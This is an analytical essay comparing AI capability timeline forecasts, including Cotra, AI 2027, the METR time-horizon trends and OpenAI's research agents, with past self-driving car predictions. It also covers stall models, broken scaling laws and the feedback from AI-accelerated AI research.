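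On the figures available in late November, Cotra's March correction looks too large, and the January forecast it replaced may turn out to be closer. The November figure, a working week, is about 40 hours, which is the upper end of the range in the January forecast. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, it would grow to about 50 hours by the end of December. But the November figure comes from a different set of tasks and reached the public second-hand, so it cannot settle the question.

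Cotra had also given a 10% chance that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2026, and kept that figure in March. In November, OpenAI still described people as central to its research. Events given a 10% chance should not happen nine times in ten, so this is almost no evidence about whether Cotra's estimate was good.

### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published its scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In it, AI takes over coding in 2027 and speeds up its own development until it far exceeds human abilities. The group's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, already expected this to take longer than the scenario showed, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*.

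In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) moved the group's median date for fully automated coding three to five years later, mainly because of changes to its model. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for automated coding earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved the dates only slightly earlier and reported somewhat more confidence in them.

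Three months later, the group made its largest move towards earlier dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They define this as the point when a company would rather keep its AI researchers than the world's best human team. Kokotajlo had given even odds of reaching it before 2029. Lifland's median had been about 2030, according to a statement quoted in *Quickly, There's No Time*.

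The main cause was a METR report on Anthropic, published on 5 November. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, though it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues convert this to a 1.7-fold acceleration from AI. In August, even the group's most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November.

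They then used several methods to estimate a new date. Extrapolating the recent improvement in "research taste", the ability to choose promising experiments, gave July or September 2027. Extrapolating from staff reports of how much AI sped up their work gave mid-2028. Keeping only the runs of the old model that matched METR's estimate gave February 2027. The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the methods extrapolate from a recent period of rapid improvement, and several use the same data from one company.

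Outsiders can't check the most important of those data. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but the company redacted the key evidence as commercially sensitive, according to *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (Mother Jones, 2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration, in an analysis cited by *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

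If spending is responsible, progress could slow when budgets stop growing, whereas progress driven by AI itself could keep getting faster. *Quickly, There's No Time* accepts the move towards earlier dates but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and warns that some people treat a possibility as the expected outcome.

It is too early to judge the new forecast for 2027, but many of the failed dates for driverless cars also followed a year of rapid progress. If METR's estimate is roughly correct, the group's August forecast gave too little weight to the possibility of rapid acceleration.

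### How large were the errors?

Comparing the errors requires a common scale. For a forecast of a date, one can divide the time the event took by the time the forecaster allowed. For a forecast of a level, one can count the doublings between the forecast and the result.

| Forecast | Expected | Result so far | Size of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk's coast-to-coast drive | 14 months | About 110 months | Nearly 8 times too short |
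| Musk's million robotaxis | 1,000,000 by the end of 2020 | About 1,300 in December 2026 | Nearly 10 doublings, six years after the deadline |
| *AI 2027* on measurable progress in 2025 | 12 months of progress | About 75% of the expected pace | 1.3 times too short |
| Single S-curve | Ceiling near 4 hours | About 40 hours | 3.3 doublings too low |
| Cotra's January median | 24 hours at the end of 2026 | About 40 hours in November | 0.7 doublings too low |

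The S-curve's error equals about a year of progress at the recent doubling time and about two years at the long-run rate. That is much less than the eight years by which Musk's first target was late, but the S-curve has had only ten months in which to go wrong, compared with nine years for Musk's target. If time horizons keep doubling, the S-curve's error will grow with every release.

The errors also differ in what they rule out. A forecaster who gets the date wrong for driverless cars may still be right that they will arrive, whereas a claimed ceiling on AI is permanently disproved once a model passes it. There may still be a higher ceiling.

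### Why famous cases cannot give an error rate

People remember these forecasts because they failed badly, so counting the failures on each side doesn't show whether optimists or sceptics are wrong more often. Suppose that 1,000 people predict a plateau in various technologies and 700 are right. If journalists write about ten of the 300 failures and none of the successes, readers will see only wrong predictions.

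Some correct forecasts get little attention. For example, anyone who predicted in 2004 that telephone speech recognition would barely improve for the next five years was right. Counting repeated forecasts separately also distorts the record. Musk predicted a date each year for the same product, with the same incentives, so his seven misses are much closer to one piece of evidence than to seven.

Calculating an error rate requires a complete list of forecasts, written down in advance, and a rule for scoring them. Brooks's scorecards meet most of that standard, as does Lifland and Kokotajlo's review of their own scenario, *AI 2027*. Lifland and Kokotajlo first estimated that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted, then raised this to about 75% with more data. Even with a written list, the score can depend on the scorer's choices. Their forecast of coding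 time horizons has different versions because the graph they originally published contained an error. Actual progress was 1.04 times as fast as one version and 0.66 times as fast as another.

The review also cites a survey of forecasters that covered several measures of the AI industry. Their predictions for the same year were too optimistic on one measure and too pessimistic on another. They expected the best score on a test of fixing real software faults to reach 88% by the end of 2025, but it reached 81%. The combined revenue of the leading AI companies was about twice what they expected.

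## How can a forecast allow for stalls?

Forecasters can estimate how often stalls happen and how long they last, even if they can't predict when progress will stall. A forecast that includes these estimates gives a range of dates, each with a probability, whereas extending the trend line gives only one date.

### A model of climbs and stalls

Suppose a system must double its performance five times to reach a target, and each doubling takes a year when work goes well. Extending this trend puts the target five years away. Now suppose each doubling also has a one-in-three chance of running into a two-year stall. These numbers are invented to illustrate the method.

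The average number of stalls is 5 × 1/3, or about 1.7, and each lasts two years, so the mean delay is 3.3 years. The system meets the five-year date only if all five doublings avoid a stall, which has a probability of (2/3)<sup>5</sup>, or 13%.

| Stalls | Probability | Years to reach the target | Chance of reaching it by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13% | 5 | 13% |
| 1 | 33% | 7 | 46% |
| 2 | 33% | 9 | 79% |
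| 3 | 16% | 11 | 95% |
| 4 or 5 | 5% | 13 or 15 | 100% |

Extending the line therefore gives the earliest possible date, and the median is nine years. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Mean delay in years | Chance of meeting the original date |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 3.3 | 13% |
| One-in-ten chance of a stall | 1.0 | 59% |
| Even chance of a stall | 5.0 | 3% |
| Stalls last six months | 0.8 | 13% |
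| Ten doublings needed instead of five | 6.7 | 2% |
| Half of all methods never stall, and the rest have a two-in-three chance at each doubling | 3.3 | 50% |

The last row shows how much the forecast depends on whether stalls are independent. The average chance of a stall is still one in three and the mean delay is unchanged, but the chance of meeting the original date rises from 13% to 50%. If methods really differ this much, the first stall is evidence that more will follow, and the forecaster should then expect a longer delay at every remaining step.

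Adding a future stall to a forecast based on a long-run average partly counts past stalls twice, because the average already includes them. In the volunteers' records of Tesla's supervised cars, the distance between critical disengagements doubled every 1.1 years on average between early 2022 and June 2026, a period that included about two years of little progress. Without those two years, each doubling took about seven months. At that pace, the cars would reach Roth's target for driving without supervision in spring 2029. One more two-year stall would delay that to 2031, and two would delay it to 2033. The long-run average gives mid-2031, which is a reasonable central date but doesn't show how widely the possible dates vary.

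The model also leaves out sudden improvements. Tesla says its v15 software cut critical interventions 25-fold, which is about 4.6 doublings in one release and would be enough to reach Roth's target. The volunteers may not confirm that figure, but reasoning training did improve language models suddenly. A forecast that allows for stalls but not jumps will tend to predict dates that are too late.

### Testing a curve on later results

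A forecaster still has to decide which curve to extend. A fair way to compare curves is to hide the latest results, fit each curve to the earlier ones, and see which predicts the hidden results best. This penalises complicated curves that merely fit noise in the earlier results.

Epoch AI used this method to compare eight curves on four measures of AI ability. It fitted each curve to the models released before a cutoff date, measured its prediction error on later models, then moved the cutoff forward one release and repeated the process. It chose in advance to judge the curves mainly on their predictions for the six months after each cutoff. To check whether a curve had won by luck, it left out one observation at a time and looked for a change in the winner. The separate lines for reasoning models and other models won on three measures, but several accelerating curves did nearly as well on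 individual measures, so the test could not establish the exact growth rate.

The winning pair of lines also benefited from hindsight. Nobody forecasting in early 2024 could have drawn a separate line for reasoning models, because none had been released. And the comparison could not have favoured a curve with a ceiling, because none of the eight curves has one.

A six-month test is also weak evidence for a forecast several years ahead. An exponential fitted to the start of an S-curve can predict the next value to within 9% and still be about four times too high three steps later.

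The best test of a forecast is to publish it before the results exist. METR published its seven-month doubling time for AI time horizons in early 2025. In January 2026, it reported that models measured during 2025 had improved at a rate consistent with that trend. Epoch AI, however, finds that time-horizon growth sped up by 40% in October 2024, which would shorten the doubling time to five months.

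Both descriptions can fit the same measurements. Over one year, the time horizon grows 3.3-fold at the slower rate and 5.3-fold at the faster one, a 1.6-fold difference. METR's upper error bound for a leading model was 2.3 times its estimate, so a year of releases is hardly enough to distinguish the two rates.

### Scaling laws with breaks

An ordinary power law has one exponent, so it cannot describe a system that improves slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, joined several power laws into one smooth curve. With a single break, their formula is

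error = *E* + *A* · *n*<sup>−*a*</sup> · (1 + (*n*/*d*)<sup>1/*f*</sup>)<sup>−*cf*</sup>

*E*, *A* and *a* are the floor, size and exponent of an ordinary power law, and *n* is the amount of data or another input. The break comes at *n* = *d*, and a smaller *f* makes it sharper. When *n* is well below *d*, the bracket is close to 1 and has little effect. When *n* is well above *d*, the bracket contributes a factor of about (*n*/*d*)<sup>−*c*</sup>, so the exponent changes from *a* to *a* + *c*.

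If *a* is 0.1 and *c* is 0.4, multiplying the data by ten removes 21% of the error above the floor before the break and 68% after it. If *c* equals −*a*, the exponents cancel and the curve plateaus after the break. Each additional break needs another bracket and three more constants.

Caballero and colleagues fitted this curve and four simpler ones to results from smaller training sets, then predicted the results from larger ones. Their curve was the most accurate on 69% of the 72 image-classification tasks and 75% of the 20 language tasks.

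Later tests were less favourable. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared the same kinds of curve on more data. The table shows the curves' typical prediction errors, in percent.

| Method | Image tasks | 192 language-model curves | Curves on which error falls, rises and falls again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law with a floor | 8.2 | 5.5 | 11.4 |
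| Power law that can start flat | 4.2 | 4.1 | 9.1 |
| Broken power law | 4.1 | 10.0 | 4.7 |
| Lee and colleagues' method | 2.8 | 2.7 | 3.4 |

The broken power law was much better than the simpler curves where error changed direction. On the language-model curves it was the worst of the three, probably because the extra constants fitted noise. On the image tasks it was the most accurate in most individual comparisons, but its average error was almost the same as that of the power law that can start flat.

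Caballero and colleagues found a more basic limit when they trained a small model to add four-digit numbers. Its error began to fall steeply at about 415 training examples, but they could predict the rest of the curve only after including results from training on at least 720. In a simulation without noise, they still needed results from up to 415. They conclude that no existing method can predict what follows a sharp break that lies well beyond the data.

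Lee and colleagues point out that a flat stretch is ambiguous for the same reason. The curve may be nearing its floor, or it may not yet have reached the point where error starts to fall. Their method uses a neural network, trained on 1.6 million artificial curves, many with breaks, to predict a range of likely outcomes instead of a single line. But they never trained it to predict a new break in a curve that is currently falling, because "almost anything could happen". Its range therefore covers uncertainty about the current trend but not the chance that the trend will end.

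### Forecasting the inputs

Forecasters can't see a distant break from a curve, so they need other evidence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, reviews the available methods. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, here means AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Language models drafted most of the review, and the four researchers checked and revised it.

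According to the review, trend extrapolation is useful because it starts from measurements and lets forecasters check whether several trends, such as computing power, test scores and time horizons, agree. Its main weakness is that it assumes continuity, so it "cannot predict discontinuities", whether breakthroughs or plateaus. A measured trend may also be a poor indicator of general intelligence, particularly once developers start optimising for the test.

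Forecasting the inputs can reveal a reason for a slowdown before the slowdown appears in the results. According to Sarma and colleagues, the computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010. Fivefold growth for four more years would multiply it by 625. If the cost of each calculation fell to a quarter of today's over that time, a training run would still cost about 156 times as much as it does now.

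Suppose companies cannot afford this and growth slows to twofold a year, so that each increase in computing power takes 2.3 times as long. If computing power were the only cause of progress, a seven-month doubling time would lengthen to 16 months. If half of progress came from better methods, and these kept arriving at the old pace, it would lengthen to about ten months. Such a forecast can be wrong about the budget or about the share of progress due to computing power, but other people can check both assumptions.

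Small changes in such assumptions can still move the forecast by decades. Sarma and colleagues describe a 2020 model by Ajeya Cotra that estimated when developers would have enough computing power for AGI, with a median of about 2050. Later analyses that used newer trends in similar models got central dates around 2030.

The review also lists possible causes of another "AI winter" (a long period of weak progress and investment): a technical plateau, a shortage of computing power, tighter credit, public backlash or regulation. Forecasters can watch all of these except the plateau without relying on test scores. But the review doesn't work out what a winter would look like, and mostly assumes that investment and progress will continue.

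### Comparing with past projects

Another method is to ignore a project's details and look at how long similar projects took compared with what was promised. Google's Sergey Brin promised public self-driving rides within five years, and driverless ones took about eight, or 1.6 times as long. Musk's coast-to-coast drive took nearly eight times as long as promised. Applying those two ratios to a new five-year promise gives a range of about eight to 40 years.

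The method corrects for optimism even when nobody knows which problem will cause the delay. Its weakness is that the result depends on which projects the forecaster chooses. Argo AI closed before it had a product, so its ratio has no upper limit. Leaving it out makes the record look better, while collecting only notorious failures makes it look worse. A forecaster who compared new claims with past predictions of an AI plateau, instead of with promises about cars, would correct in the opposite direction.

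Older technologies are no easier to use as a guide. Sarma and colleagues note that electricity took two to four decades to raise productivity across American manufacturing, while ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. They think historical comparisons have limited value for AGI because nothing like it has happened before.

### Why driving might be a good guide

People compare general AI to self-driving cars more often than to anything else, because both rely on neural networks and both produced impressive results early. Karpathy draws on his five years at Tesla for his own AI forecasts. In the interview where he described the march of nines, he said that some tasks have a large gap between demonstration and product, especially when failure has serious consequences. Carnegie Mellon University demonstrated a self-driving truck in 1986, almost three decades before Karpathy took a faultless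 ride in an early Waymo car.

He thinks professional software has the same gap, because one mistake can expose millions of people's personal records. OpenAI's use of its own agents provides some evidence for this. Fortune (2026) reported in September that more than half of the successful tasks on which the agents worked for four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention, which makes those tasks more like supervised driving than a driverless taxi.

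Rare errors matter more as jobs get longer. If a job has 100 steps, and each has a 1% chance of a mistake that ruins the job, an agent finishes it correctly 37% of the time. With a 0.1% chance per step, it succeeds 90% of the time. An agent that works well for an hour may therefore need to make a tenth as many errors per step before anyone can leave it alone for several days.

Real-world data may also be scarce outside driving. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) distinguishes shortages of quantity, quality and coverage. A shortage of coverage means that the existing data contain no examples of certain skills. Programmers have published huge amounts of code, for example, but few records of how a good researcher decides which experiment to run. The long tail in driving is also largely a coverage problem, and collecting more ordinary miles does little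 to solve it.

### Why it might mislead

Many tasks allow a second attempt, though some, such as avoiding a cyclist while driving, do not. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours. If failures were independent and a checker caught every one, agents given up to four attempts at each task would complete more than 90% of them.

Checking can also replace some of the march of nines. If a checker catches nine out of ten errors and the agent can correct them, reliability rises from 99% to 99.9%. Mathematicians can check proofs by computer, and programmers can run tests before releasing software.

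Real failures are not independent, though, because repeating an attempt won't help if the agent lacks the skill for the task. According to OpenAI, agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but in only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives 29% for building the environments in which models train and are tested. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that work can look finished but contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. The checker may therefore miss them.

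General AI also has several lines of research that can replace one another. Something like this happened when reasoning training took over from larger pretraining runs. Forethought likewise argues that a shortage of good internet text slowed progress in 2025 but that reinforcement learning made up for it. If three approaches each had an independent one-in-three chance of stalling, all three would stall less than 4% of the time. But the approaches are not fully independent, because they compete for the same chips and money, and a financial crisis could slow all of them at once.

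### AI that speeds up its own development

The biggest difference from self-driving cars is that better AI can help build the next AI. If this effect is strong enough, progress will be faster than any trend fitted to the past would predict. OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on two-to-four-hour research tasks between March and October 2026.

Some of that gain may come from a change in the tasks. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may now be choosing different tasks to delegate. Suppose they delegate only monitoring, where agents succeed 79% of the time, and work on the code that runs finished models, where they succeed 25% of the time. If monitoring grows from a fifth of the tasks to three-fifths, average success rises from 36% to 57% even if the agents don't improve. The mix of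 states and roads distorts Tesla's figures in the same way.

More work by agents has not yet produced a matching acceleration in results. By October, each OpenAI researcher was using 11 times as much agent working time as in May. On a version of Epoch AI's capability index, OpenAI measured progress of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only 17% faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch AI estimated for the period since late 2024. This is a weak test because the periods differ and recent work may not have reached finished models yet. METR estimated a larger speedup at Anthropic, with progress about twice as fast as in the past.

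People may also remain a bottleneck. According to Infobae, OpenAI's researchers told the company that people had supplied nearly all the main ideas behind its latest models, though one said an idea worked well only after an agent suggested a change. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that tasks that are hard to automate could slow research as they take up more of researchers' time. If agents do 80% of the work ten times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, research speeds up 3.6-fold. Increasing the agents' speedup to 100-fold raises the overall speedup only to 4.8-fold.

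Forethought argues that data shortages would slow such a feedback loop without stopping it. Progress in AI software largely means getting the same ability from less computing power and less data, so the loop would not need an ever-growing supply of examples. Forethought argues separately, about the jobs AI would take on afterwards, that a learning algorithm carries over to new tasks much better than a trained network does. A network trained on chess plays Go badly, but the algorithm behind AlphaZero, a game-playing system, could learn either game. If AI systems doing AI research invented an algorithm that learned from as few examples as people need, companies would no longer have to collect millions of examples of every job.

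That is possible, but it assumes a solution to a problem that driving developers also have strong reasons to solve. People learn to drive in tens of hours, whereas Waymo's researchers used 447,000 hours of driving to train models that only predict movements and plan paths.

Forethought accepts that the feedback loop would be slower at first, because AI would have trouble with its own inventions. Current models understand today's methods partly because people have written millions of pages about them, and no such body of writing would exist for a new method. Forethought argues that this would lengthen every step by about the same proportion. If three steps would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months, making each 50% longer gives 18, 9 and 4.5 months, so progress still accelerates.

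The conclusion depends on the slowdown being the same factor at every step. If the three steps instead took 1.5, 3 and 6 times as long, each would take 18 months and the acceleration would disappear. Forethought gives reasons to expect a constant factor but has no measurements of it. It also says a shortage of computing power, which it treats as a separate problem, could plausibly block the feedback loop.

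### Which tasks resemble driving?

Driving is most informative about tasks where a mistake does harm before anyone can correct it and where rare situations cause much of the harm.

| Task | Is a failed attempt cheap to repeat? | Can someone catch a mistake in time? | Similar to driving? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proving a theorem | Yes | Yes, with a proof checker | No |
| Writing a program with thorough tests | Yes | Usually | No |
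| Running a small AI experiment | Yes | Often | Mostly not |
| Choosing a research programme | No, it can take months | Often only after the money is spent | Partly |
| Updating software that holds personal records | Not after a leak | Not always | Mostly |
| Operating on a patient or controlling a power grid | No | Rarely | Yes |

The comparison also depends on what is being forecast. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between the date when an AI system with some ability first exists, the date when people widely use it, and the later date when it changes the economy. Most of the failed forecasts about cars concerned widespread use. METR's time horizon requires success only half the time, so it is much closer to measuring the kind of early ability shown in Karpathy's first ride in a Waymo car.

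Driving is therefore a better guide to when a hospital could leave an AI system unsupervised than to when one will first match a good doctor on a test. It is a poor guide to AI research, where a failed small experiment usually wastes only some computing time. Large training runs are an exception, because an unnoticed fault can waste weeks of computing on thousands of chips. OpenAI's agents completed only 35% of the tasks that involved launching training runs.
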